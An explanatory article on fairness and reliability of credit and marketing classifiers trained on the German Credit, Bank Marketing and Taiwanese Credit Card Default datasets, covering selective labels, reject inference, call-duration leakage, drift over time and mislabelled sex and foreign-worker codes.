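# Fairness and reliability of credit-risk and marketing classifiers built on public banking datasets

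## The datasets, and how a classifier turns them into decisions

A classifier is a computer program that learns from past cases with known results to predict the result of a new one. Banks use classifiers to predict which loan applicants are likely to repay, and which customers are likely to buy a savings product if an agent phones them. These predictions help decide who gets credit and offers, so researchers in algorithmic fairness, a branch of computer science, study whether classifiers serve different groups of people equally well and what to do when they don't.

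Testing a classifier for fairness requires records that include facts about each person, the group they belong to, and the outcome of the loan or marketing call. Banks seldom publish such records, so researchers rely on a few public datasets. The main ones from banking are German Credit, Bank Marketing and Credit Card Default.

### What the files contain

German Credit holds 1,000 loans. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, trace them to a regional bank in southern Germany, which made them between 1973 and 1975. Twenty columns describe the borrower and the loan, including the state of the checking account, savings, length of employment, housing, age and whether the borrower had a telephone landline. A final column records whether the borrower kept to the contract, with 700 loans marked "good" and 300 marked "bad". Bad loans were deliberately oversampled,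 so this split does not reflect the bank's real losses. Most researchers use *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the release in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a free archive of datasets kept by the University of California, Irvine. The code table in that release, which explains what each value in a column means, has severe errors. The repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is the corrected version.

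Bank Marketing records a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns to sell term deposits, which are savings locked in for a fixed period. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* contains two versions. The older one has 45,211 rows and 16 columns besides the outcome. The newer one has 41,188 rows, covers May 2008 to November 2010, and has 20 columns besides the outcome, five of them national economic indicators such as the three-month Euribor, an interest rate at which banks lend to one another. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports a ratio of 1 subscriber to 7.55 non-subscribers in the older version, so subscribers make up 11.7% of its rows.

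The original study, *A Data-Driven Approach to Predict the Success of Bank Telemarketing* (Moro, Cortez and Rita, 2014), used data that differ from both public versions. It covered 52,944 contacts up to June 2013, of which 12.38% succeeded, and included the client's sex. The public versions leave out sex, so fairness studies of this file compare age groups, or married with unmarried clients.

Credit Card Default covers 30,000 card holders in Taiwan. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), its 23 columns give each client's credit limit, sex, education, marital status and age, along with the repayment status, bill and amount paid for each month from April to September 2005. The outcome is whether the client defaulted the following month, and about 22% did. The file codes default as 1, so some papers call default the "positive" outcome. Lending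 research more often counts repayment as positive, as German Credit's users do, which makes about 78% of the outcomes positive.

| | German Credit | Bank Marketing | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | 1,000 | 45,211 or 41,188 | 30,000 |
| Columns besides the outcome | 20 | 16 or 20 | 23 |
| Origin | Southern Germany, 1973–1975 | Portugal, from 2008 | Taiwan, 2005 |
| Positive outcome | Repaid as agreed | Subscribed to a term deposit | Did not default the next month |
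| Share with that outcome | 70% | 11.7% (older version) | 78% |
| Fairness papers using it, 2014 to mid-2021 | 35 | 19 | 11 |

### How they became standard

The last row of the table comes from Fabris and colleagues, who searched seven conferences and a range of workshops for papers with words such as "fair", "bias" or "parity" in their titles. They found 558 and recorded every dataset those papers used for training, testing or auditing. The two most used datasets come from outside banking. Adult, with 118 uses, is for predicting whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, and COMPAS, with 81, covers the re-arrest of defendants in one Florida county. More than 100 of the 226 datasets appeared only once. The search would have missed papers with less obvious titles, so the counts are more useful for ranking datasets than for measuring their total use. By that ranking, German Credit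 is the field's usual lending example.

Precedent probably explains much of this. Fabris and colleagues point out that influential early papers used Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, which gave later researchers good reason to use the same data when comparing new methods with old ones. The datasets are also useful because they come from actual human dealings, contain protected attributes (characteristics, such as sex or age, on the basis of which the law or the analyst forbids unequal treatment), and have outcomes that differ between groups, giving researchers a gap to study. Using a familiar dataset also reassures readers that nobody made up the data to make the algorithm look good.

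Convenience probably contributes to the datasets' popularity too. German Credit is very small and has no missing values, and fairml's *German Credit Data* documents a copy that loads in the statistical language R with a single command. Bank Marketing is popular well beyond fairness research. By April 2026, Google Scholar listed 1,461 citations of the paper by Moro and colleagues.

Researchers still use these datasets despite repeated criticism of the data. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) use German Credit as the motivating example for a new way of weighing a lender's profit against applicants' welfare. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) trained 18 classifiers on Bank Marketing and the same 18 on the Taiwanese data, then tested a procedure that learns which to rely on as cases arrive one at a time. They compared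 clients by marital status in Bank Marketing and by sex in the Taiwanese data.

### From a row to a loan

Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, follow one row of the German Credit dataset, which describes a borrower they name Alice. She wants to borrow 1,567 Deutsche Mark (DM) for twelve months to buy a television. She is 22, a skilled employee, with less than 100 DM in savings and one credit at the bank, and she has paid her existing credits on time.

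Some of this description is wrong because it relies on the faulty code table. In a German-language table for the same loans from the University of Hamburg, the purpose code that Verma and Rubin read as a television stands for furniture, and Alice's credit-history code stands for a borrower who had no earlier credits or had paid them all back. Her "one credit" is this loan, since the column includes the current one. Somebody rescaled the loan amounts before publication, keeping their order, so 1,567 DM is not the real sum, and the original figures are unknown. Alice may also be a single man, because her code for sex and marital status also covers single men. These errors don't affect the classifier's calculations, which use the codes rather than their labels.

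The arithmetic runs as follows. Verma and Rubin turned the columns into 48 numbers, many of them yes-or-no answers such as "has no checking account", and trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant to get a total z, and converts that total into a probability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

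A total of 0 gives a score of 50%, and higher totals bring it closer to 100%. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. Verma and Rubin trained on 90% of the rows and tested on the other 10%, repeating this ten times with a different 10% held out each time.

Alice's score, the classifier's estimate of the probability that she will repay, was 88%, which corresponds to a z of about 2. Changing a single column has a limited effect on the score. For example, her code for sex and marital status had a weight of −0.08, and replacing it with the highest-weighted code in that column, 0.16, would raise her score to roughly 90%.

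A score is not yet a decision. For that the bank needs a threshold, the score above which it grants the loan. Gupta and colleagues derive the best threshold for the lender from what each combination of decision and outcome earns or costs, and a simplified case shows the reasoning. Let the bank gain G on a loan that the borrower repays, lose L on one that goes bad, and neither gain nor lose when it refuses. If p is the probability of repayment, lending brings in pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is positive whenever

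p > L / (G + L)

If a good loan earns the bank 100 DM and a bad one costs it 400 DM, the threshold is 80% and Alice gets her loan. If a bad loan costs 900 DM, the threshold rises to 90% and the bank refuses her, although nothing about her has changed. (In German Credit's own cost table, accepting a bad borrower is five times as costly as refusing a good one.) The rule assumes that p is the true probability, but a bank has only the score to use instead.

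The outcome column records Alice as good, so at the 80% threshold the classifier was right about her.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Judging the classifier as a whole requires counting these results over many people. Suppose a classifier sorted all 1,000 borrowers in German Credit as shown below. Only the figures in the bottom row are real; the others are round numbers made up for this example.

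| | Repaid | Did not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 630 | 120 | 750 |
| Refused | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people who have the positive outcome, here repayment, regardless of what the classifier decides. It is 700 of 1,000, or 70%. The true positive rate is the share of people with the positive outcome whom the classifier accepts, 630 of 700, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the positive outcome whom the classifier accepts, 120 of 300, or 40%. The positive predictive value is the share of accepted people who repay, 630 of 750, or 84%.

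The distinction between the last figure and the other two is easy to lose, and it matters later. A reliable borrower who wonders about her chances should look at the true positive rate. A bank manager with a book of approved loans cares about the positive predictive value. The two depend on each other through the base rate. Writing b for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates and PPV for the positive predictive value,

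PPV = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

At Bank Marketing's base rate of 11.7%, with the same 90% true positive rate and 40% false positive rate, the positive predictive value drops from 84% to 23%. The classifier separates the two groups as well as before, but there are so many more non-subscribers that even 40% of them far outnumber the subscribers.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not show this. In the table it is 81%. A program that predicted "no" for every customer in Bank Marketing would be right 88% of the time but would not identify any of the customers who would buy a deposit.

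### From a row to a telephone call

An imaginary customer of the Portuguese bank might be a 34-year-old technician who is single and has a university degree, a housing loan and no other debts, and whom the bank did not contact in earlier campaigns. In the newer version of the dataset, the customer's row would also include the month, the weekday, the number of calls in the current campaign and the economic indicators at the time.

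The length of the last call, recorded in seconds, strongly predicts whether a client subscribes, but it has to be removed before any realistic scoring because a bank can't know it before making the call. Le Quy and colleagues found that 98.5% of clients whose last call took less than two minutes did not subscribe, while 48.4% of those whose call lasted more than ten minutes did. Moro, Cortez and Rita (2014), in *Bank Marketing (with social/economic context)*, the description that accompanies the data, advise using the column only for benchmark comparisons and discarding it from models meant for actual prediction. Results on this file that include call duration therefore look much better than a bank could achieve in practice.

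Suppose a classifier without the column puts the technician's chance of subscribing at 15%. A lender would reject a loan applicant with a 15% chance of repaying, but a phone call costs little. If a call costs €5 and a subscription earns the bank €100, any score above 5% justifies the call, so the agent phones the technician.

In practice, the number of agents may limit how many clients a bank can call. Moro and colleagues designed their system for managers who rank clients by score and decide how many to contact, which sets the threshold indirectly. They trained four types of model on contacts up to June 2012, tested them on the 1,293 contacts of the following year, and retrained them as new results came in. The best model was a neural network, and the half of clients it scored highest included 79% of the subscribers. In the table's terms, that is a true positive rate of 79% with half of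 the clients accepted, so the positive predictive value was 0.79 / 0.5, or 1.58 times the base rate. Calling clients at random would have given a positive predictive value equal to the base rate.

Calling more people would have found more of the subscribers but also bothered more of the non-subscribers. When the bank lowers the threshold, the true positive rate and the false positive rate each rise or stay the same. The ROC curve plots the first rate against the second for every possible threshold, and the area under it summarises how well the scores rank people, regardless of which threshold the bank chooses. The neural network's area was 0.8, on a scale where random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

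These classifiers can produce unequal results between groups, for instance by refusing reliable young borrowers more often than reliable older ones. Their numbers can also be unreliable, either because borrowers scored at 88% do not repay 88% of the time, or because a gap between two groups is due to chance in which hundred borrowers were tested.

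## What the outcome columns measure

Every rate in the previous section compares a classifier's decisions with the outcome column, so a fairness result can be no more reliable than that column. A lender wants to know whether an applicant would repay if given the loan, but German Credit records outcomes only for loans the bank agreed to make. Bank Marketing records how calls ended, while a marketing manager wants to know whether a call would lead a client to a suitable product.

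### Compliance with a contract

The 1994 release of German Credit in the UCI Machine Learning Repository describes the task as sorting people into good and bad credit risks. The repository's page for the corrected version, South German Credit, defines the outcome column more narrowly, as whether the borrower complied with the credit contract. Fabris and colleagues define a good loan more specifically still, as one on which the borrower paid every instalment on time. On that reading, a borrower who paid one instalment late and then cleared the debt is in the same category as one who stopped paying in the second month. The column also leaves out how much the bank lost, which a lender needs to know to set its threshold.

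Fabris and colleagues distinguish what researchers aim to measure from what they observe. Their example is COMPAS, where the column meant to capture reoffending instead records re-arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. The same problem can arise in lending if a bank treats groups differently after making the loan. If staff phoned long-standing customers about a missed payment before recording it, but gave newer customers no warning, the column would make newer customers look less reliable than they were. The repository's description of South German Credit does not explain how staff recorded missed payments.

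The oversampling of bad loans also distorts the gaps between groups' default rates. The compilers drew a stratified sample, picking good and bad loans separately. Suppose 5% of the bank's loans really went bad. To raise that share to 30% in the sample, the compilers would have to pick bad loans at about eight times the rate of good ones. Two groups of borrowers with real default rates of 4% and 6% would then have rates of about 25% and 34% in the sample, so the gap would grow from two percentage points to about nine.

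If the compilers chose at random within each class, changing the proportions of the classes does not affect the true positive rate, which counts only people who repaid, or the false positive rate, which counts only people who did not. It does change the positive predictive value, which for the example classifier in the previous section would rise from 84% to 98% at a base rate of 95%. Scores trained on the sample also underestimate the probability of repayment, though an analyst who knows the real default rate can correct them.

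### Borrowers the bank turned away

All 1,000 rows describe people to whom the bank lent money. Nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and the bank did not refuse them at random. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for recorded outcomes that exist only for people the decision-maker selected. Credit Card Default has the same gap because it covers only people who already held a card.

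A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, with the same mix of risks. The bank lends to low- and medium-risk applicants from group A, but only to low-risk applicants from group B.

| Risk | Applicants in each group | Share who would repay | Accepted from A | Accepted from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 95% | 500 | 500 |
| Medium | 300 | 80% | 300 | 0 |
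| High | 200 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

In each group, 815 people would repay (475 low-risk, 240 medium-risk and 100 high-risk). The bank makes 800 loans to group A and 715 are repaid, so 10.6% default. It makes 500 loans to group B and 475 are repaid, so 5% default. A dataset built from these loans would show group B defaulting less than half as often as group A, even though the groups differ only in how strictly the bank treated them. If the bank were strict enough with a group that was riskier overall, that group would still look safer.

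The harm to group B would be invisible too. Of the 815 reliable applicants in each group, the bank accepted 88% in group A and 58% in group B. An analyst could not calculate this gap of nearly 30 percentage points in the true positive rate from the loan data, because the data leave out the 340 reliable people the bank refused in group B.

Real lenders turn away riskier people on average, as a sample from Kreditech, a German provider of small consumer loans, shows. Kreditech gave some customers loans without scoring them first. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that these customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those accepted through the usual scoring. Kreditech accepted 39,579 applicants and rejected 18,047, so if the unscored customers resembled applicants as a whole, the rejected applicants would have defaulted about 3.2 times as often as the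 accepted ones.

Some datasets include refused applicants but use the lender's decision as the outcome. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) uses 1.1 million American mortgage applications, with approval as the outcome. A classifier trained on that column predicts lenders' decisions, including any unfair ones, rather than whether applicants would have repaid.

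### Guessing the missing outcomes

Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. Whether it can work depends on why their outcomes are missing. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) sets out the standard cases, using X for an applicant's recorded attributes, y for repayment and a for whether the bank accepted them.

- Outcomes are missing completely at random if P(a | X, y) = P(a), as they would be if the bank accepted people by lottery.
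- Outcomes are missing at random if P(a | X, y) = P(a | X). The bank's decision may depend on the recorded attributes, but among people with the same attributes it has no further connection with who would repay.
- Outcomes are missing not at random if such a connection remains. This can happen when staff act on information that the file omits, for instance by overruling a good score because the applicant has a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt.

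If the risk categories in the example are a recorded column, the outcomes are missing at random. An analyst could correctly assume that medium-risk applicants in group B would have repaid 80% of the time, like those in group A. A simple method called augmentation applies this assumption by giving accepted borrowers extra weight. Here each accepted medium-risk borrower would count twice, once for themselves and once for a refused applicant in group B. The method cannot help with the 400 high-risk applicants, because the bank accepted no one in that category.

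Now suppose that loan officers refused the medium-risk applicants in group B because they had correctly noticed signs of trouble that they never recorded, and that only 40% of these people would have repaid. The dataset would be identical, because the refused applicants would have the same attributes and their outcomes would still be blank, so no statistical test of the data could tell the two situations apart. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that when outcomes are missing not at random, reject inference rests entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether the model is appropriate.

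Other methods replace this assumption with a different one. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes Heckman's two-stage model, which estimates the lender's decision and the borrower's default together. The model allows unrecorded factors to affect both, but the analyst has to assume a mathematical form for that connection. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) instead uses refused applicants' later credit reports to see how they handled other debts. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one loan product on their report. This approach still assumes that people handle a car loan or a credit card much as they would have handled the loan they did not get.

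Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, tests a more ambitious method on the records of another German bank. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. Augmentation would work poorly on these records because the bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. As a result, one standard weighting counts a single accepted borrower as 307 applicants.

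The method Bücker examines relies on a shadow variable, a column that helps predict repayment but has no influence of its own on the bank's decision. Any connection between this column and acceptance must then run through repayment, so an analyst can work out how far the bank's decisions tracked repayment in ways the other columns do not explain.

In 2013 Bücker and co-authors used months at the current address as the shadow variable for this bank. A shadow variable must predict repayment without influencing acceptance. This column had no detectable influence on acceptance, but it hardly predicts repayment. Its chi-squared per degree of freedom was 0.33, and the usual standard is 10. Bücker then checked all 13 characteristics in the bank's scorecard. Only the credit bureau score met the standard, at 16.8, but it could not serve as a shadow variable because it had the third-largest influence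 on the bank's decisions. Bücker also found no usable column in 1.8 million applications from 2014 to Lending Club, an American online lender that publishes data on its declined applicants.

Bücker also proves that this should be expected. A lender building the best score it can to predict default will use any column that improves the prediction, so the columns it leaves out would not help an analyst predict repayment. The proof assumes that the analyst and the lender use the same kind of model, so a column might still qualify if it predicts repayment in a way that the lender's model cannot represent.

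The 2013 estimate for the German bank is very uncertain. It implied that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good risk than for a bad one with the same recorded characteristics. Bücker's recalculated 95% range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000 times, and Bücker has not shown that even this range is wide enough.

An analyst can still learn a little by assuming a limit on the problem. Bücker assumes that, among existing customers with identical records, the bank was at most 1.65 times as likely to accept someone who would repay as someone who would not. Nine of the scorecard's weights looked statistically significant when Bücker analysed accepted borrowers alone. Under this limit, only one of them, the weight for the lowest credit bureau class, still had a definite sign at 95% confidence.

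A more direct solution is to lend to some applicants whom the model would reject and see whether they repay. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested this on three real-world datasets. Approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. Doing so lowered the lender's accuracy but improved the quality of its rejections, so a lender that tracked only accuracy would see no reason to try it.

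None of this is possible with German Credit. The file has no rows for refused applicants, so an analyst cannot assign them outcomes, and nobody can now lend to the people the bank refused in 1973 to see whether they would repay.

### The result of a telephone call

Selective labels are probably a smaller problem in Bank Marketing. According to *IBMMS Decision Support Tool For Management of Bank Telemarketing Campaigns* (2015), the public data come from 17 campaigns that the bank ran through its own contact centre. Moro and colleagues write that, at the time of their study, the bank called every client in its database. If the earlier campaigns worked the same way, the data include people whom a more selective bank would have skipped.

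The outcome column records whether the client subscribed, not whether the call caused the subscription or the deposit was good for the client. In the data of Moro and colleagues, some clients had rung the bank about something else, and the agent offered them a deposit during the call. The direction of the call was the second most influential of their 22 attributes, but the public files have no column for it, so an analyst can't tell which clients rang the bank.

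Call duration is a more serious problem. The dataset's documentation, which 1010data's *Bank Marketing Data Set* reproduces, explains that a call of zero seconds always means "no", and that the agent already knows the answer by the time a call ends. This problem is called leakage, because information from the outcome leaks into the columns used to predict it. Long calls presumably go with subscriptions because interested people ask questions and opening a deposit takes time.

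Researchers have treated the duration column inconsistently. *Modeling the Telemarketing Process using Genetic Algorithms and Extreme Boosting* (2023) aims to help telemarketing teams draw up lists of clients to call, but duration comes first in its table of selected features. *Deeply-Learned Generalized Linear Models with Missing Data* (2022) followed the documentation and removed duration, but gave its strong correlation with the outcome as the reason. Such a correlation would normally be a reason to keep a predictor. Duration has to be removed because the bank learns it only after the call, too late to use it in choosing whom to call.

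The number of contacts in the current campaign needs care for a similar reason. It includes the last contact, so a manager planning a first call cannot know whether the final count will be one or five.

The exact drop in performance without duration is hard to determine. Moro and colleagues report that in earlier work they obtained good models only by using attributes such as duration, but they do not give results for the same model on the same calls with and without it. They also report that the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.929 on randomly chosen calls to 0.794 on later ones. The model did not use the length of the call it was predicting in either case, so this drop does not measure the effect of removing duration.

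The results Moro and colleagues got while building their model give a rough idea of how well a model can perform without the duration column. Using interest rates, the month, the context of the call and some facts about the agent and the client, their model had an area under the curve of 0.810 on randomly chosen calls. Adding the bank's internal client profiles raised it to 0.927. The public files lack those profiles, so a model trained on them without duration would probably score closer to 0.810. Accuracy is a poor measure of this loss, because a classifier that always predicts "no" scores only 12 percentage points below a perfect one.

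### A subscription rate that kept changing

The older version of Bank Marketing lists its calls in date order. *Protected probabilistic classification* (Vovk, Petej and Gammerman, 2021) found that 3.5% of the first 10,000 calls succeeded, compared with 14.0% of the rest, and that the rate rose sharply near the end of the file. Moro and colleagues' private data continue to June 2013, and about 40% of the contacts in the final year of that data succeeded.

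Singh and colleagues removed 10,700 rows with missing values from the newer version and split the rest by calendar month, combining the different years. Of the clients last contacted between January and August, 11.33% subscribed, compared with 19.79% for September to December. *Deeply-Learned Generalized Linear Models with Missing Data* dropped the month as irrelevant to the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Le Quy and colleagues also found that the outcome depended directly on the month.

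The change was much larger for young clients:

| Subscription rate | January–August | September–December |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 18.75% | 57.3% |
| 25 and over | 11.1% | 19.02% |
| All clients | 11.33% | 19.79% |

The gap between the age groups grew from about 8 percentage points to 38. But only about 2% of the 4,790 clients in the later months were under 25, so the 57.3% figure is based on roughly 100 people.

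Moro and colleagues suggest an economic explanation for the changes over time. In their model, the chance of a subscription rose as the three-month Euribor fell. They cite research suggesting that the expected relationship, in which lower interest rates discourage saving, reversed after the 2008 financial crisis, perhaps because people worried about the future and saved more. The bank also made far fewer contacts, falling from about 1,000 a month up to June 2012 to about 110 a month in the following year. The smaller campaign may have reached different people, in which case part of the increase in the subscription rate reflects whom the bank contacted.

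Whatever the cause, models trained on early calls do badly on later ones. Vovk and colleagues trained seven standard types of model on the first 10,000 calls and tested them on the remaining 35,211. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.56 for a decision tree to 0.73 for gradient boosting, which combines many small trees. They do not mention removing call duration, so the models probably scored this low even with the information it leaks about the outcome.

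Vovk and colleagues then added a procedure that adjusts the scores as results come in, and the areas rose to between 0.81 and 0.90. The procedure still helped after they shuffled the client descriptions among the rows, making the descriptions useless for prediction. Part of the improvement therefore came from knowing when the bank made a call, which would not help a manager choose between clients on the same day. The improvement was smaller when the procedure received only every hundredth result.

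Random test splits hide the problem because they let a model train on calls made after the ones it is tested on. Singh and colleagues split the data by month and found that accuracy fell by 10–15% for some models.

### Questions the columns can answer

German Credit can be used to compare error rates between groups of borrowers whom the bank accepted. It can also show what would have happened if the bank had been stricter, since a stricter bank would have lent to a subset of the same borrowers. It can't show what would have happened if the bank had been more lenient, because it has no outcomes for the people the bank refused. This seriously limits its use in fairness research, where the usual concern is that a bank refuses reliable people from a disadvantaged group.

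Bank Marketing can show which clients were more likely to say yes during a given period, if the analyst removes the duration column and tests the model on calls made after those used for training. A gap between age groups in one period is weak evidence about the next, particularly when one group has only about 100 members. The dataset can't show whose decisions a call would change, because it has no comparison group of similar clients whom the bank didn't call.

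## What the data say about sex, age, nationality and marital status

To compare how a classifier treats two groups, an analyst needs a column that shows who belongs to each group. German Credit has one column for age, one that combines sex with marital status, and one for foreign workers. Bank Marketing has columns for age, marital status and job. The age columns are sound. German Credit's combined column can't support the comparison between men and women that researchers usually make with it, and the dataset's standard release reverses the labels for foreign workers.

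### One code for single men and married women

The 1994 release of German Credit stores sex and marital status as a single code, and its code table labels each value. In *South German Credit Data* (2019), the statistician Ulrike Grömping corrected these labels after comparing them with older German documentation. The counts below come from the University of Hamburg code table, which gives each category's share of the good and bad loans.

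| Code | Label in the 1994 release | Corrected meaning | Borrowers | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | Divorced, separated or married women | Divorced, separated or married women, and single men | 310 | 109 |
| 3 | Single men | Married or widowed men | 548 | 146 |
| 4 | Married or widowed men | Single women | 92 | 25 |

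The 1994 release also has a fifth label, for single women, but no row uses it, so the old labels would mean that the bank lent to 548 single men and no single women. The corrected labels give a more believable mix of borrowers for West Germany in the 1970s.

According to the Hamburg table, the codes are points that reflect how experienced loan officers rated each category. Single men and married women share a code because both received two points. This was enough for scoring an applicant, but nobody can tell a person's sex from two points.

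### What the rows can and can't reveal about women

Researchers who use the old labels count 310 women and 690 men. Le Quy and colleagues, for example, report that 35.2% of the women and 27.7% of the men were bad customers. Under the corrected labels, the group of 310 consists of women and single men, and the group of 690 includes 92 single women.

The rows alone barely constrain the true default rate for women. The 92 borrowers with code 4 are certainly women, and 25 of them had bad loans. Of the 310 borrowers with code 2, 109 had bad loans and 201 had good ones, but the file doesn't show which of them were women.

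Women's default rate would be lowest if the women with code 2 were exactly the 201 people with that code who repaid. The data would then include 293 women with 25 bad loans, a default rate of 8.5%, compared with 38.9% for men. The rate would be highest if they were exactly the 109 who did not repay. The data would then include 201 women with 134 bad loans, a rate of 66.7%, compared with 20.8% for men. Neither extreme is likely, but an analyst who has only the rows can't tell whether women defaulted more or less often than men.

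The Hamburg table reports the two groups in code 2 separately. Its percentages imply 106 divorced, separated or married women, of whom 34 had bad loans, and 204 single men, of whom 75 did. These counts add up exactly to the totals for code 2, which is a reason to trust them. Across all the codes, 59 of 198 women (29.8%) and 241 of 802 men (30.0%) had bad loans.

On these figures, the gap of more than seven percentage points that fairness papers report between men and women disappears. Much of it came from single men, who make up two-thirds of the people the old labels count as women and had a bad-loan rate of 36.8%. Single women, whom the old labels count as men, had a rate of only 27.2%. The corrected code table has no category for widowed women, so if the bank lent to any, nobody knows which code they received.

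The totals are still not enough to test a classifier for fairness by sex, because the test requires the sex of each person the classifier accepts or refuses. According to the Hamburg figures, 139 women repaid their loans, made up of 67 single women and 72 of the 201 reliable borrowers with code 2. Suppose a classifier accepts 60 of the single women and 150 of the 201 borrowers with code 2. If all 51 of the borrowers it refused in code 2 were women, the true positive rate for women would be 81 of 139, or 58%. If none were, it would be 132 of 139, or 95%. The results on this file would be the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the classifier is badly unfair to women or very generous to them.

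Dropping code 2 leaves 690 borrowers whose sex is certain, but the women are all single and the men are all married, widowed, divorced or separated. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from either sex or marital status.

### How the error persisted

Researchers kept using the column after Grömping's correction. Fabris and colleagues name eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that treat sex as a protected attribute in German Credit. They blame scattered information about datasets, which kept the correction from reaching the people who needed it. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) reviewed 142 fairness publications that had appeared by 2021. Of the 22 that used German Credit, 10 reported extracting sex or gender from it. Some of those 10 may predate the correction.

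Software also spreads the mistake. The copy of the data in fairml, a package for building fair models, has a ready-made column with the values male and female, so people who start from that copy don't see the combined code and have no reason to suspect a problem.

Le Quy and colleagues split the combined code for sex and marital status into two columns. They found a direct statistical link between sex and age, and asked whether a model made fair by age would also be fair by sex. Since two-thirds of the people they counted as women were single men, the link probably exists because single people tend to be young.

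The error still appeared in April 2026, when Gupta and colleagues used the old labels to divide the German Credit borrowers into men and women. In one experiment, they assumed that women gain more than men from receiving and repaying a loan. By the Hamburg figures, about two-thirds of the borrowers to whom they gave this larger benefit were single men.

Their main argument still holds. They prove that a lender can sometimes reduce inequality between groups, at little cost in profit, by making some decisions partly at random, and the proof applies to any two groups, however they are labelled. Many papers that use German Credit only to compare algorithms also hold up, because the algorithms were still tested on two groups with different default rates. But these papers can't support claims about how a lending model treats women.

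The Taiwanese Credit Card Default dataset is a better choice for that purpose because it has a separate column for sex. Le Quy and colleagues count 18,112 women, of whom 20.8% defaulted, and 11,888 men, of whom 24.2% did.

### Foreign workers and other wrong labels

According to the 1994 release, 963 of the 1,000 borrowers were foreign workers and 37 were not. The corrected version reverses these figures. The column's German heading is *Gastarbeiter*, or guest worker, the word for people who came to West Germany under its labour recruitment programmes. The column doesn't record nationality as such, and a foreign doctor or executive may well not have counted as a guest worker.

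With the old labels, 30.7% of foreign workers had bad loans, compared with 10.8% of everyone else, so being foreign appears to almost triple the risk of default. The corrected labels swap the two groups, so the rate for foreign workers is 10.8%.

That figure is weak evidence that guest workers were safer borrowers, since it represents 4 bad loans among 37 people. Three more would have raised it to 19%. The bank may also have been stricter with guest workers, which would make those who got loans look safer as a group. The loan officers' points give this explanation some support. In most columns, the category a lender would prefer has more points, and guest workers received one point where other borrowers received two. A guest worker may therefore have needed better savings or a steadier job to get the same loan.

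Wrong labels also affect columns unrelated to protected attributes. In the Hamburg table, only about half of the people with no checking account were good customers. Le Quy and colleagues report 88.3% for this group, but that figure belongs to people who had at least 200 DM in their account or had received their salary there for at least a year.

Correcting the housing labels makes the results look less sensible. About 71% of the borrowers are home owners under the old labels but tenants under the corrected ones. With the corrected labels, about 41% of owners had bad loans, compared with 26% of tenants, and most lenders would expect the reverse. The points still support the correction, because they rank owners first, then tenants, then people who live rent-free, as a loan officer plausibly would, whereas under the old labels people who live rent-free rank first.

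### Age in German Credit

Age does not have these problems because the file records it in years rather than in codes that can be misread. Most researchers compare borrowers aged 25 or under with everyone older, a split that Le Quy and colleagues trace to earlier work by Kamiran and Calders. The Hamburg table uses narrower age bands, so readers can check whether 25 is a reasonable cutoff.

| Age | Borrowers | Bad loans | Share with bad loans |
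|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or under | 190 | 80 | 42% |
| 26–39 | 511 | 142 | 28% |
| 40–59 | 248 | 65 | 26% |
| 60–64 | 28 | 7 | 25% |
| 65 or over | 23 | 6 | 26% |

The default rate falls sharply after age 25 and then hardly changes, so the usual split at that age matches a real feature of the data. Splitting at 40 instead would give default rates of 32% for the younger group and 26% for the older one, shrinking the gap from 15 percentage points to less than 6.

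The bank's loan officers also treated youth as a risk. Their scale gave one point to borrowers aged 25 or under and five to those aged 60 to 64. The table supports the low rating for the youngest borrowers, but it gives little reason to prefer a 62-year-old to a 35-year-old.

The oversampling of bad loans also inflates this gap. If 5% of the bank's loans really went bad, as in the earlier example, the default rates would be about 8% for young borrowers and 4% for older ones. Young borrowers would still be nearly twice as likely to default, but more than nine in ten of them would repay.

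### Age, marital status and job in Bank Marketing

Researchers group the clients in Bank Marketing in different ways. Simson and colleagues examined nine papers that used the dataset and found three protected attributes (age, marital status and job), three ways of dividing clients by age, and two versions of the file. The papers combined these choices in seven different ways. One paper treated both age and job as protected, and another did not explain how it had processed its protected attribute. Such choices can change which classifier looks fairest, as a later section describes.

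The most common age split compares clients between 25 and 60 with everyone younger or older. Le Quy and colleagues count 43,214 clients in the middle group of the older version and 1,997 in the other. The smaller group includes both 20-year-old students and 75-year-old pensioners, who probably have very different reasons for wanting a term deposit. If a classifier favoured the pensioners and neglected the students, the two effects could cancel out and the group as a whole would appear to be treated fairly. Papers also differ on whether clients who are exactly 60 belong in the middle group.

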